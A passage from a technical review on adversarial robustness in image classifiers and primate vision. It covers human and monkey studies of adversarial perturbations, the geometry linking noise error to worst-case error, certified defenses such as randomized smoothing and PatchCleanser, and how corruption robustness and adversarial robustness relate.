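Veerabadran and colleagues ran the cat and dog task without a time limit, with 50 new participants online. The error rate was 13.5% with the real perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped one, so extra time did not remove the effect. The 4.6-point difference is within the range for brief exposures, although the participants and viewing conditions differed too much for an exact comparison. The researchers suspect that the perturbations covered parts of the image that people needed, which might also explain some of the original effect.

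An exposure of 63 ms also probably does not exclude recurrence. *The dominance of feedback mechanisms for perception in the central visual field* (2026) concludes from masking experiments with a tilt illusion that feedback dominates perception unless people see the image for less than 20 ms. This figure may not apply to object recognition, which is much more complex than judging tilt. If short exposures made human vision more feedforward, people's errors should also become more like those of feedforward networks. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* found no such increase in similarity for any of ten networks, even at 17 ms, although it did not use adversarial perturbations.

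### Small perturbations without a time limit

In their main experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues used much smaller perturbations, with limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16 on the scale from 0 to 255. People saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a given category. Both versions obviously showed the same object, so the object itself could not decide the answer. Just under 400 people took part in each of three experiments:

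- In one, the perturbations made a cat, for example, more or less cat-like to the networks. People tended to agree with the networks, but the perturbations might simply have sharpened or blurred the picture.
- In another, one version had a perturbation toward a different category and the other had the mirror image of that perturbation. This controlled for the size and texture of the change, though not for how visible it was.
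- In the last, the two versions had perturbations toward two different categories, and the question alternated between them. People might have to say which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat.

The last design is the strongest because people answered differently about the same pair of images depending on the question, which a general preference for the sharper or less distorted picture can't explain. Averaged over all perturbation sizes, people chose the networks' answer at a rate 5 to 7 percentage points above chance.

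Even at a perturbation limit of 2, people chose the version that the networks favoured 52% of the time, reliably above chance. A network not used to compute the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. If we assume that the perturbation determined some choices and the rest were random, it determined about 4% of the human choices and 71% of the network's.

People are therefore sensitive to some of the same patterns as networks, even when they have enough time for recurrence. But they showed this sensitivity through a slight preference between two pictures, which is not a recognition error. When they had to name the object in a single image, they made few errors even at a limit of 16.

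The design of such tasks also matters. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often predict which label a machine would give to an adversarial image. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, attribute much of this agreement to educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. Agreement fell to near chance when they controlled the choice of images and answers. Veerabadran and colleagues' alternating questions and matched pairs guard against some of these problems, but their task also asks people to guess.

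They list four differences that might explain why networks are so much more sensitive than people. Networks learn from poorer data, learn only to classify, represent objects and depth at best implicitly, and usually lack recurrence. To support the point about recurrence, they cite the sparse coding theory of Paiton and colleagues and the feedback network CNN-F. This support is weak because sparse coding layers failed under white-box attack and the attacks used to test CNN-F were unreliable.

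### Perturbations from adversarially trained networks

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, obtained far larger effects by changing the network that computed the perturbations. They used several versions of ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and the others with adversarial training at different limits on perturbation size. People recruited online saw each image for 200 ms without a mask and chose among nine kinds of animal.

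The main analysis used L2 limits of up to 30 on the perturbations, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and the researchers estimated that random changes of up to 30 do not affect what people see. On their project page, Gaziv and colleagues note that studies of attacks on networks typically use limits of 3 or less.

Perturbations from the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. With perturbations from a network adversarially trained at a limit of 3, people failed to name the original animal about 90% of the time. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong animal, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. People were still somewhat more robust than networks of the same adversarially trained type, and it took about twice the perturbation to produce the same error rate in people.

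The table compares the three experiments on people. The third column converts each limit to the largest L2 size it would allow on an image of 224 by 224 pixels:

| | Limit | Largest L2 size | Viewing | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 32 of 255 per value | 49 | 63 or 71 ms, then masks | 4 to 9 points more errors than with flipped perturbations |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | 2 of 255 per value | 3 | unlimited | 52% of choices as the networks predicted |
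| Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo | L2 of 30 | 30 | 200 ms, no mask | about 90% of answers no longer correct |

The perturbations in the last row had an effect many times larger than those in the first, even though they were smaller and people had more time. The tasks differed, but the most obvious explanation is that the adversarially trained network was a better guide to human vision. The effects in the earlier experiments may therefore have been weak more because the attacks were weak than because people are robust to such perturbations.

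McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) help explain why the choice of network matters so much. They fitted 14 networks to functional MRI responses from four people. The networks predicted responses to new photographs about equally well, but tiny perturbations drastically changed most of their predictions. A perturbation computed on one standard network often had little effect on the predictions of another, while perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks transferred better. Because two standard networks can disagree this much, it is poor evidence of the brain's robustness if a perturbation computed on one of them fails to affect the brain. The study made no new recordings, so it doesn't show how the brain would respond to these perturbations.

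The strongest objection to the 2023 result is that the perturbations may be too large. An image is adversarial only if its original label is still correct, so if a picture of a dog has been changed enough to look like a frog, answering "frog" is not really a mistake. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) cite work by Tramèr and colleagues showing that an L2 limit above 20 is large enough for someone to paste in a different object without using any model.

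Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo partly answer this objection. Blending in a real picture of the target animal under the same limit had no effect, so the limit doesn't make the task trivial for every method. Their perturbations also had an effect at limits far below 20, and the probability of choosing the target animal passed 10% at a limit of about 9. But that effect is much weaker than 60%, and the objection still applies to the headline figures.

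The effect on people stayed about the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 ms. Recurrence has enough time to act within 800 ms, so it evidently does not correct these perturbations. However, no mask followed the images, so processing could continue after even the shortest exposure, and the result therefore doesn't compare vision with and without recurrence. Recurrence might still reduce the effect of smaller perturbations, or of perturbations that leave the picture looking like the original animal.

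### Perturbations aimed at neurons in IT

Guo and colleagues attacked neurons instead of choices. They recorded from 21 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of a macaque over six days. Their method worked as follows:

1. Start with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and add an output for each of the 21 sites.
2. For each site, use projected gradient descent to find perturbations that should raise or lower the predicted response the most, and keep the more effective one.
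3. Show the monkey the clean and perturbed images for 100 ms each, with a gray screen for 100 ms in between.
4. Retrain the network on the recorded responses and repeat with new images the next day.

They defined a site's sensitivity as

s(ε) = average over images of [maximum of |r(x) − r(x + δ)|] / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the site's responses to clean images. If a site's firing rate varies by 40 spikes per second across images and a perturbation changes it by 20, the sensitivity is 0.5. This puts neurons and network units on the same scale.

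The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than units near the output of an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than the corresponding units in two adversarially trained networks. The neurons' measured sensitivity is a lower bound, since a better attack could only raise it. A better attack would therefore strengthen the finding that the neurons are no more robust than adversarially trained units, but it might shrink their tenfold advantage over the ordinary network. The attack did improve over time, with its effect at an L2 limit of 1 growing 2.7-fold between the second and the sixth day.

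An L2 change of 1 is smaller than turning a single pixel from black to white. In a separate test, people asked whether two images were identical were right 51% of the time at this size, where chance was 50%. At 2.5, perturbations typically raised a site's response to images from its least preferred category to the level of its most preferred one. At 10, the average response reached 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the preferred category.

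These results contradict the idea that primate vision is robust because its individual neurons are. Guo and colleagues suggest that perception might be less robust than people think, or that some mechanism in the IT population or a later area corrects the neurons' errors. Recurrence could correct them, but it may not be necessary. Object recognition draws on many neurons, and a perturbation aimed at one of them may leave the rest almost unchanged. A feedforward decoder that sums the responses of hundreds of neurons would then produce nearly the same output.

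Later recordings from three monkeys support this possibility. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) designed perturbations to excite one IT site without affecting its neighbours. One site that fired at 54 to 294 spikes per second for clean images averaged 514 for the perturbed ones, while the other recorded sites typically changed little. The researchers found the perturbations nearly invisible and propose that many different states of IT may correspond to similar percepts, but they did not test what the monkeys perceived.

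The 2025 study also indicates how much an attack loses when it is designed on a model of the neurons instead of the neurons themselves. The model predicted stronger and more precise effects than the monkeys' neurons showed. The researchers then simulated a monkey using units from the same network and fitted the model to it with as much data as ImageNet contains. The ratio of intended effects to side effects was still five times lower than predicted. An attack designed on a model can therefore achieve much less than a white-box attack, even when the model has the right architecture.

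### Early and late responses

Neither set of recordings shows whether recurrence reduces the effect of a perturbation. Both studies counted all the spikes between 70 and 170 ms after the image appeared, without separating early from late responses. This window contains the first wave of activity and the typical solution time of 145 ms for Kar and colleagues' challenge images. But it includes only 20 ms of the period after 150 ms, when inactivating part of the prefrontal cortex impaired IT. If recurrence removed the effect of a perturbation that late, the total count would hardly change.

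Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues did vary the viewing time. They showed some images for about 180 ms, close to the length of a normal fixation, and found no significant difference from the usual 100 ms. But they measured responses over the same time window in both cases, so the longer presentation added at most a few tens of milliseconds of visual input that could affect the measurements.

Feedforward networks predict early neural responses better than late ones, so an attack designed with such a network probably exploits early activity more effectively than later processing. Late responses would then look robust even if they were equally vulnerable to a perturbation aimed at them. Using a recurrent model would not necessarily help, since the recurrent networks that Dunnhofer and colleagues tested did no better than feedforward ones.

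No published recordings seem to divide IT's response to adversarial images into early and late parts, but Guo and colleagues' data might allow it. Each image appeared 200 ms after the previous one, and IT takes at least about 70 ms to respond, so the late part could be measured from 150 to about 270 ms. If the perturbation's effect faded in that period, recurrence might have corrected it. To rule out that the attack was aimed at the wrong moment, researchers would also need to fit a model to the late responses and compute new perturbations from it.

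## Why average robustness says little about the worst case

FlyNet kept almost all its accuracy under random noise, but optimized textures fooled it easily. This is unsurprising given the geometry of high-dimensional images. We can also use that geometry to estimate how well a network would have to handle noise before we could expect it to resist attacks.

### Random noise and the distance to the nearest error

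Suppose that a flat boundary separates the images a network gets right from those it gets wrong, as in a linear classifier, and that a given image lies at a distance d from it. We add Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across. That part is a single random number with standard deviation s, however many pixels there are. The error rate under noise is therefore

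m = Φ(−d/s)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Solving for the distance gives

d = −s Φ⁻¹(m)

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses this formula to connect the two kinds of robustness.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose these run from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation s of 0.1, and the network's error rate m under this noise is 1%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the boundary is 0.23 away. The noise has a typical length of s√150,528, or about 38.8. The network correctly classifies about 99% of images at that distance, but a change 167 times shorter makes it err if it points in the right direction. Spread evenly over the image, this change alters each value by about 0.0006, less than a sixth of one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

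The ratio grows with the square root of the number of pixel values, because more values make the noise longer without moving the boundary. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the ratio is about 24. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) found a similar gap in a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs, which tolerated random noise at least 15 times larger than the smallest adversarial change. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) extended the analysis to curved boundaries that do not bend too sharply.

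The next table applies the formula to other error rates, with s still at 0.1:

| Error rate under noise | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| one in a million | 0.48 |
| one in a billion | 0.60 |
| about 10⁻¹⁹⁷ | 3.00 |

Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance. A distance of 3, the L2 limit Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo used to adversarially train their most effective network, would require an error rate too low for any test set to measure. The network could also reach this distance by tolerating stronger noise, but at an error rate of 1% it would need to tolerate s = 1.29, which is more than the whole range from black to white.

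### Curved boundaries

Real networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error PGD found was close to the formula's prediction.

Individual images can depart from the formula. With s = 0.08, one network mistook 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph for a miniature poodle. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, but a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label found a different error at 0.024.

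A low error rate under noise can't rule out errors like this. A thin region of misclassified images could extend almost to the clean image and take up so little space that random noise never lands in it. Alternatively, the errors could all lie far from the clean image, making that image safer than the formula suggests.

However, by the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −s Φ⁻¹(m) of an error, whatever the shape of the decision boundary. If the noise has standard deviation s = 0.1 and the error rate m is 1%, at least half of the copies are within about 0.23 of an error. This bound applies to any classifier, recurrent or not.

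### The argument for a common cause

Ford and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same geometry. If the errors under noise and the nearby adversarial examples belong to the same region of misclassified inputs, moving that region farther from the original image should reduce both.

Their experiments partly support this. Adversarial training raised a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under shot noise (the graininess of low-light photographs) from 59.3% to 82.8%. Training on Gaussian noise also made networks somewhat more robust to attacks. Several published defenses that had only hidden their gradients (gradient masking), including denoising and JPEG compression, brought no improvement under Gaussian noise. Accuracy under noise is therefore a useful check on a recurrent network that seems to resist attacks. If the network is no more accurate under noise than its feedforward baseline,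 gradient masking becomes a more likely explanation for its apparent resistance.

But passing this check doesn't show that a network is robust. Under the formula, a large improvement in accuracy under noise can imply only a small improvement in robustness to attacks. Ford and colleagues conclude that substantial L2 robustness on ImageNet would probably require almost perfect accuracy under strong noise, unless the boundary is far from flat. Such accuracy is hard to achieve. One of their networks, trained on CIFAR-10 images with noise of s = 0.15, classified 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of the noisy test images.

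Noise training mainly increased the amount of noise a network could tolerate, while adversarial training mainly increased the distance to the nearest error. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) notes that training on an average over random perturbations has not made classifiers robust enough to small worst-case ones. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) found that in high dimensions, noise training reduced accuracy by more than its marginal gain in adversarial robustness seemed to justify.

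The common cause also doesn't cover every kind of damage. On the most severe loss of contrast, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network got 55% of images right, and the ordinary one got 86%. On handwritten digits, an adversarially trained network did worse than an ordinary one even under Gaussian noise (78.2% against 96.9%). It had apparently learned to turn each pixel black or white, which removes small changes but not large ones. The argument is strongest for noise that, unlike occlusion, spreads equally in all directions.

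### Turning noise robustness into a guarantee

Accuracy under noise does give a worst-case guarantee if the classifier takes a vote over noisy copies of the image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build such a classifier, g, from any base network f. To classify an image, g adds Gaussian noise to many copies of it, runs f on each and returns the most common answer.

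Let p_A be the probability that f gives the most common answer to a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer for every perturbation with an L2 size below

R = (s/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

With two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the radius R becomes s Φ⁻¹(p_A). If s is 0.5 and the network gives the same answer for 99% of the noisy copies, R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

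This is the earlier formula for distance, but it now holds for a boundary of any shape. An attacker who changes the image by δ shifts the cloud of noisy copies by δ. The old and new clouds overlap, so the vote can change only gradually. Cohen and colleagues prove that the attack does the most damage when the base network has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Even then, after a shift of length 1, the original class keeps Φ(2.33 − 1/0.5), or about 63%, of the votes. It can lose its majority only when the shift reaches a length of 1.16.

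The guarantee applies to g and not to f, because f alone gives only one answer at one point. With s = 0.5, the noisy copies of a 224 by 224 image lie about 194 away from it, and almost none fall within the certified radius of 1.16. The base network could therefore misclassify everything inside that radius, including the clean image, without noticeably changing the vote. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes the method as smoothing the jagged parts of the base network's boundary. With two classes and a linear f, f and g are identical because the boundary is already flat.

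The vote is expensive. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each image, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. They also had to train the base network on noisy images. The table shows their results on ImageNet, with the best noise level for each radius:

| L2 radius | Certified accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 | 67 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37 | 57 | 0.50 |
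| 2.0 | 19 | 57 | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12 | 44 | 1.00 |

Unlike accuracy under a particular attack, certified accuracy is a lower bound that holds even for attacks not yet invented, with a small allowance for sampling error.

The guarantee is much weaker for L-infinity limits. On a 224 by 224 image, a limit of 8/255 allows perturbations of L2 size up to 12.2, about four times the largest radius in the table. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) proves that the noise needed for such limits grows with the number of pixels until it obscures the image.

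### Random masks and the worst mask

Occlusion also produces a gap between average and worst-case accuracy. Suppose an opaque square of 100 by 100 pixels can cover any part of a 224 by 224 image, which gives 125 × 125 = 15,625 possible positions. If 1% of the positions cause an error on each image, accuracy under random masks is 99%, but worst-case accuracy is zero because every image has about 156 such positions. A test with ten random masks per image would find none of them for about 90% of the images.

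An attacker could try every position of the square. But neither attackers nor researchers can check every arrangement of scattered occluders, because there are about 6 × 10⁵⁷ ways to hide half of an image divided into 196 patches. Tang and colleagues chose the visible parts of objects at random, so their accuracies are averages over masks, and some masks could still make recognition fail.

Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, searched directly for masks that make networks fail. They used nine large squares in fixed positions and tested networks on all 45 combinations of two, including each square paired with itself. Some combinations hid the object completely, but networks trained with randomly placed masks also failed on some images where the object was still recognizable.

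The researchers then trained networks on approximately the worst pair of masks for each image. They chose the single mask that raised the loss most, then added the second mask that raised it most further. In a vision transformer, this training raised the share of ImageNet images for which the network passed every case from 52.5% to 57.7%. Random masks had evidently left errors that a targeted search could find and training could partly remove.

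### Patches that add misleading content

An attacker can replace part of an image as well as mask it. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes uniform occlusion, in which every covered pixel takes the same value, from non-uniform occlusion, in which the values can differ. If an attacker optimizes those values, the occluder becomes an adversarial patch.

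In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues optimized a patch to make networks classify images as "toaster" on average over many photographs, positions, sizes and rotations. VGG16 classified a banana on a table correctly with 97% confidence. When a printed copy of the patch was placed beside the banana, VGG16 classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. The banana was still in view, so there was no hidden part to fill in. In digital tests, the optimized patches worked far better than a picture of a real toaster. Brown and colleagues suggest that networks learn to label the most salient item in a picture, and that the patch is more salient than any real object.

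A network can handle damaged patches better than another and optimized patches worse. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, compared a transformer, DeiT-small, with a ResNet50 of similar size, accuracy and training. They divided each image into 196 patches and either damaged some of them with noise, blur and other common corruptions or replaced a few with adversarial patches. The table gives the percentage of previously correct answers that became wrong:

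| | ResNet50 | DeiT-small |
|---|---|---|
| 32 corrupted patches | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| 96 corrupted patches | 18.2 | 7.4 |
| All 196 patches corrupted | 49.8 | 38.9 |
| 1 adversarial patch | 30.6 | 61.5 |
| 2 adversarial patches | 59.3 | 95.4 |
| 4 adversarial patches | 87.2 | 100 |

A single adversarial patch covering 0.5% of the image hurt the transformer's performance more than corrupting the whole image did. Gu and colleagues trace both results to attention. The transformer gave corrupted patches less attention, which helped it ignore them, but adversarial patches drew its attention. Recurrent networks that select which evidence to keep, like the one Thorat and colleagues built, might have the same weakness, since an attacker can optimize a patch to be selected.

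Robustness to masks can nevertheless protect against patches if it covers every mask. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, use a set of masks large enough that at least one of them covers any patch of a given size. Their method works in two rounds:

1. Cover the image with each mask in turn and classify the results. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. If they disagree, take each mask that led to a minority answer and combine it with every mask in the set. If all of these combinations give the same minority answer, return it. Otherwise discard it.
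3. If no minority answer survives, return the majority answer.

If the base network classifies an image correctly under every pair of masks, an attacker can't change the final result by adding a patch. The mask that covers the patch leads to the correct answer, and adding any second mask doesn't change that. If a different first mask leads to a wrong minority answer, that answer is rejected because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct answer.

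With this method, Xiang and colleagues reached 83.9% accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs and certified 62.1% of them against a square patch covering 2% of the image. As with randomized smoothing, the guarantee applies only to the whole procedure, and the same base network may still classify the patched image as a toaster if given it directly.

### What lateral connections would have to change

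For a network to resist every perturbation up to a size ε, its lead for the correct answer has to survive the most harmful one. Let M be the score of the correct class minus the highest other score after the last recurrent step, and let L be the fastest rate at which M can change anywhere in the permitted ball. The answer is safe if

M > Lε

*Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) uses the same kind of bound for a network's loss. In a recurrent network, L must include the effect of the perturbation through every step. Lateral connections can therefore guarantee a larger safe distance only by raising M relative to L. If they scale both by the same factor, as in a single inhibitory unit, the guaranteed distance stays the same.

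Even lateral connections that remove most of the noise can leave a network vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. In a layer whose activity can vary in 10,000 independent directions, for example, they might shrink any disturbance by 90% in every direction except one. Random noise in the layer would then shrink by about 90%, and the activity for noisy images would move much closer to that for clean ones, as Choksi and colleagues observed in their feedback networks. But a disturbance along the remaining direction would keep its full size, and an attacker with access to the weights could search for that direction. To prevent this, the lateral connections would also have to shrink disturbances in the most harmful direction, without shrinking the differences between categories.

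Similarly, a network that settles into attractors resists worst-case perturbations only if the clean starting state is far from every edge of the region from which the network reaches the correct state. That region may contain 99% of noisy starting states and still have an edge very close to the clean one.

Filling in missing parts doesn't ensure worst-case robustness, because an attacker can supply false evidence, which misled the Hopfield network more easily than missing evidence did. A robust network would need to discount false evidence even when an attacker has optimized it to look trustworthy. Explaining away might help against a visible patch if the network recognized the patch as a separate object, but it probably wouldn't help against a faint perturbation.

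We can use error rates under noise to roughly estimate how much recurrence would increase the distance from an image to its nearest error. On strongly noisy digits, Spoerer and colleagues' BT network had an error rate of 8.7%, compared with 17.4% for the feedforward B-K. If these rates applied to each image separately and the boundaries were flat, BT's nearest errors would be about 1.45 times as far away as B-K's. That improvement would be small compared with the 167-fold gap between random and directed changes.

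Recurrence could contribute more as part of a voting method. A lateral network that classified noisy copies of an image more consistently than a feedforward one would have a larger certified radius under randomized smoothing, and one that stayed correct under more pairs of masks would allow PatchCleanser to certify more images. Averaging a network's outputs over time steps, as Spoerer and colleagues' BL does, can't replace such a vote, because every step receives the same perturbed image and the attacker can push all of the outputs in the same direction.

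## Do networks that handle natural degradation also resist attacks? The measurements

Because of the geometry of high-dimensional images, a network can cope with almost any random damage and still fail under attack. To see how often this happens in practice, researchers have trained networks to handle either natural degradation or attacks and tested them on the other. Almost all of these networks are feedforward, so the results show how much robustness carries over without recurrence.

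### The two tests

ImageNet-C, the usual test of natural degradation, applies 15 corruptions to photographs:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise (scattered pixels with extreme values)
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness
- digital: loss of contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

CIFAR-10-C and Tiny ImageNet-C do the same for smaller images. To make easy and hard corruptions comparable, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a network's errors on each corruption over the five severities and divide the total by AlexNet's total on the same images. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 ratios, as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and ResNet-50 scored 76.7.

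A lower mCE doesn't necessarily mean that corruptions harm a network less. ResNet-50 also made far fewer errors than AlexNet on clean photographs (23.9% against 43.5%). When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the errors that the corruptions added, robustness seemed to have declined from AlexNet to ResNet.

The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack at fixed perturbation limits. The studies below mostly used PGD instead and set their own limits, so their figures cannot be compared with the leaderboard or with one another.

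### Networks trained on noise, then attacked

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, adding strong Gaussian noise to half of the images. In a second version, a small generator network learned to produce the noise that fooled the classifier most. The generator could adjust the size and frequency of the changes, but it sampled the noise for each pixel independently, so it could not produce a pattern across the image.

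The table compares these networks with an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. All columns except "noise tolerated" give the percentage of correct answers. "Noise tolerated" is the median L2 size at which Gaussian noise causes an error:

| Training | Clean | ImageNet-C | Noise tolerated | L2 attack, limit 0.12 | L-infinity attack, limit 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2 | 39.2 | 39.0 | 41.1 | 18.1 |
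| Gaussian noise | 75.3 | 49.4 | 74.8 | 49.0 | 28.1 |
| Learned noise | 75.7 | 51.1 | 136.7 | 50.1 | 28.6 |
| Adversarial | 60.5 | 29.1 | – | 58.1 | 58.5 |

Noise training raised accuracy on the 12 corruptions other than noise from 42.3% to 47.1% with Gaussian noise and 47.7% with learned noise. It also raised accuracy under attack by about ten points, but the attacks were tiny. Their L-infinity limit of 0.001 is about a quarter of one step on the 0 to 255 scale and about 1/31 of the common limit of 8/255. Even so, the attacks made more than 60% of the noise-trained networks' correct answers wrong, compared with about 3% for the adversarially trained network.

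Of the two noise-trained networks, the one trained on learned noise tolerated almost twice as much Gaussian noise, but its accuracy under attack was only about one point higher. If the decision boundaries were flat, the distance from an image to the nearest error would have grown in proportion to the noise tolerated, and accuracy under attack should have risen much more.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, found no carry-over at all. They trained a ResNet-18 to sort photographs into five groups of animals while damaging the images in ten ways, including noise, blur, occlusion, contrast loss and rotation. Their robustness score is accuracy on damaged images divided by accuracy on clean ones:

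R = A_damaged / A_clean

Training on all ten kinds of damage raised the average score from 0.85 to 0.97, but raised the score under white-box PGD only from 0.00 to 0.01. Both versions scored 0.73 on perturbations transferred from another network.

The two studies probably disagree because their attacks differed in size. Laugros and colleagues drew their size limits at random from 0.005 to 0.05, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, which is 5 to 50 times the limit Rusak and colleagues used. A network whose nearest errors have moved slightly farther away will do better under a very small attack but no better under a larger one. This is roughly what we would expect from the formula relating error rates under noise to the distance of the nearest error.

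Adversarial logit pairing, a defense, is another example of robustness that doesn't carry over. Attackers had already broken it when Hendrycks and Dietterich tested it, but it still made a network's answers considerably more stable across sequences of images with small, ordinary changes.

### Adversarially trained networks on corrupted images

Adversarial training has very different effects on different corruptions. In the next table, the CIFAR-10-C figures come from Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, and the ImageNet-C figures from Rusak and colleagues, who tested networks that others had trained. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers for an ordinary network, then for an adversarially trained one:

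| | CIFAR-10-C, Wide ResNet | ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C, ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 67.7 → 82.8 | 27.0 → 19.1 | 34.3 → 34.4 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 → 80.2 | 26.8 → 30.8 | 32.8 → 31.7 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 → 83.6 | 38.7 → 21.4 | 45.1 → 22.1 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 → 85.3 | 44.8 → 53.4 | 50.5 → 54.1 |
| Fog | 90.0 → 72.6 | 45.8 → 5.8 | 49.1 → 4.6 |
| Contrast loss | 82.3 → 77.0 | 39.1 → 7.8 | 42.8 → 9.3 |
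| Average of all corruptions | 77.3 → 81.0 | 39.2 → 29.1 | 45.0 → 35.0 |

After adversarial training, every network did worse on fog and reduced contrast and better on pixelation. The clear benefit for noise on CIFAR-10-C disappeared on ImageNet-C. Part of the decline on ImageNet-C comes from the ResNet-50's accuracy on clean photographs, which fell by about 15 points with adversarial training. With or without that training, the network kept roughly half of its clean accuracy on corrupted images. But fog and reduced contrast lowered accuracy far more than this general decline can explain.

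Whether adversarial training helps with corruptions can also depend on the score. On CIFAR-10-C it raised average accuracy by almost four points, yet the mCE, here calculated relative to the ordinary network, worsened from 100 to 108. The error rate rose from 5.1% to 13.0% for changes in brightness, a ratio of 2.55, and fell from 32.3% to 17.3% for shot noise, a ratio of 0.53. Because the mCE averages these ratios, a loss of eight points where the ordinary network was nearly perfect outweighs a gain of 15 points where it was poor.

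### The frequency explanation

Yin and colleagues explain this pattern by spatial frequency. We can write any image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the image and form its large areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves change from pixel to pixel and form its fine detail. Natural images consist mostly of low frequencies, whereas noise contains all frequencies equally and so has a larger share of high ones.

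To find out which frequencies a network depends on, the researchers added one wave at a time to CIFAR-10 images, each with an L2 norm of 4. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Networks trained on Gaussian noise or adversarial perturbations made far fewer errors at high frequencies and somewhat more at the lowest. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) credits Tsuzuku and Sato with similar findings in the same year as this experiment.

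The researchers then measured how much of each corruption lies in the high frequencies:

share = ‖H(C(x) − x)‖² / ‖C(x) − x‖²

Here x is the clean image, C(x) is the corrupted one, and H is a filter that keeps only high frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training tended to improve accuracy more on corruptions for which this share was larger.

Loss of contrast has a small share because the change it makes has the same mix of frequencies as the image itself. If m is the average brightness and contrast shrinks to a fraction k, each pixel x becomes m + k(x − m), a change of (k − 1)(x − m). Adversarial training may also make low contrast harder in a more direct way. Suppose an object differs from its background by 0.2. At a tenth of the contrast, the difference is 0.02, which is smaller than the changes of up to 8/255 (about 0.03) that the network was trained to ignore.

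Frequency is only part of the explanation. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise" with the same average strength at each frequency as real fog, its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies without losing much information, but not low ones, because low frequencies carry so much of the information in natural images.

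Yin and colleagues trained a network behind a fixed filter that removed high frequencies. Its average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 83.0%, about the same as with noise training (82.9%), and it also did worse on fog and contrast loss. A recurrent network whose lateral connections smooth a layer's activity, as in KerCNNs and the model retina, could therefore do better on noise and blur for the same reason as a network with a filter.

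Such a filter would not stop an attacker. The PGD perturbations for the ordinary network contained more high frequencies than natural images do, but those for the adversarially trained network were mostly low-frequency. Yin and colleagues conclude that an attacker who searched only the low frequencies would easily find errors in an ordinary network too.

### Adversarial training with a small limit

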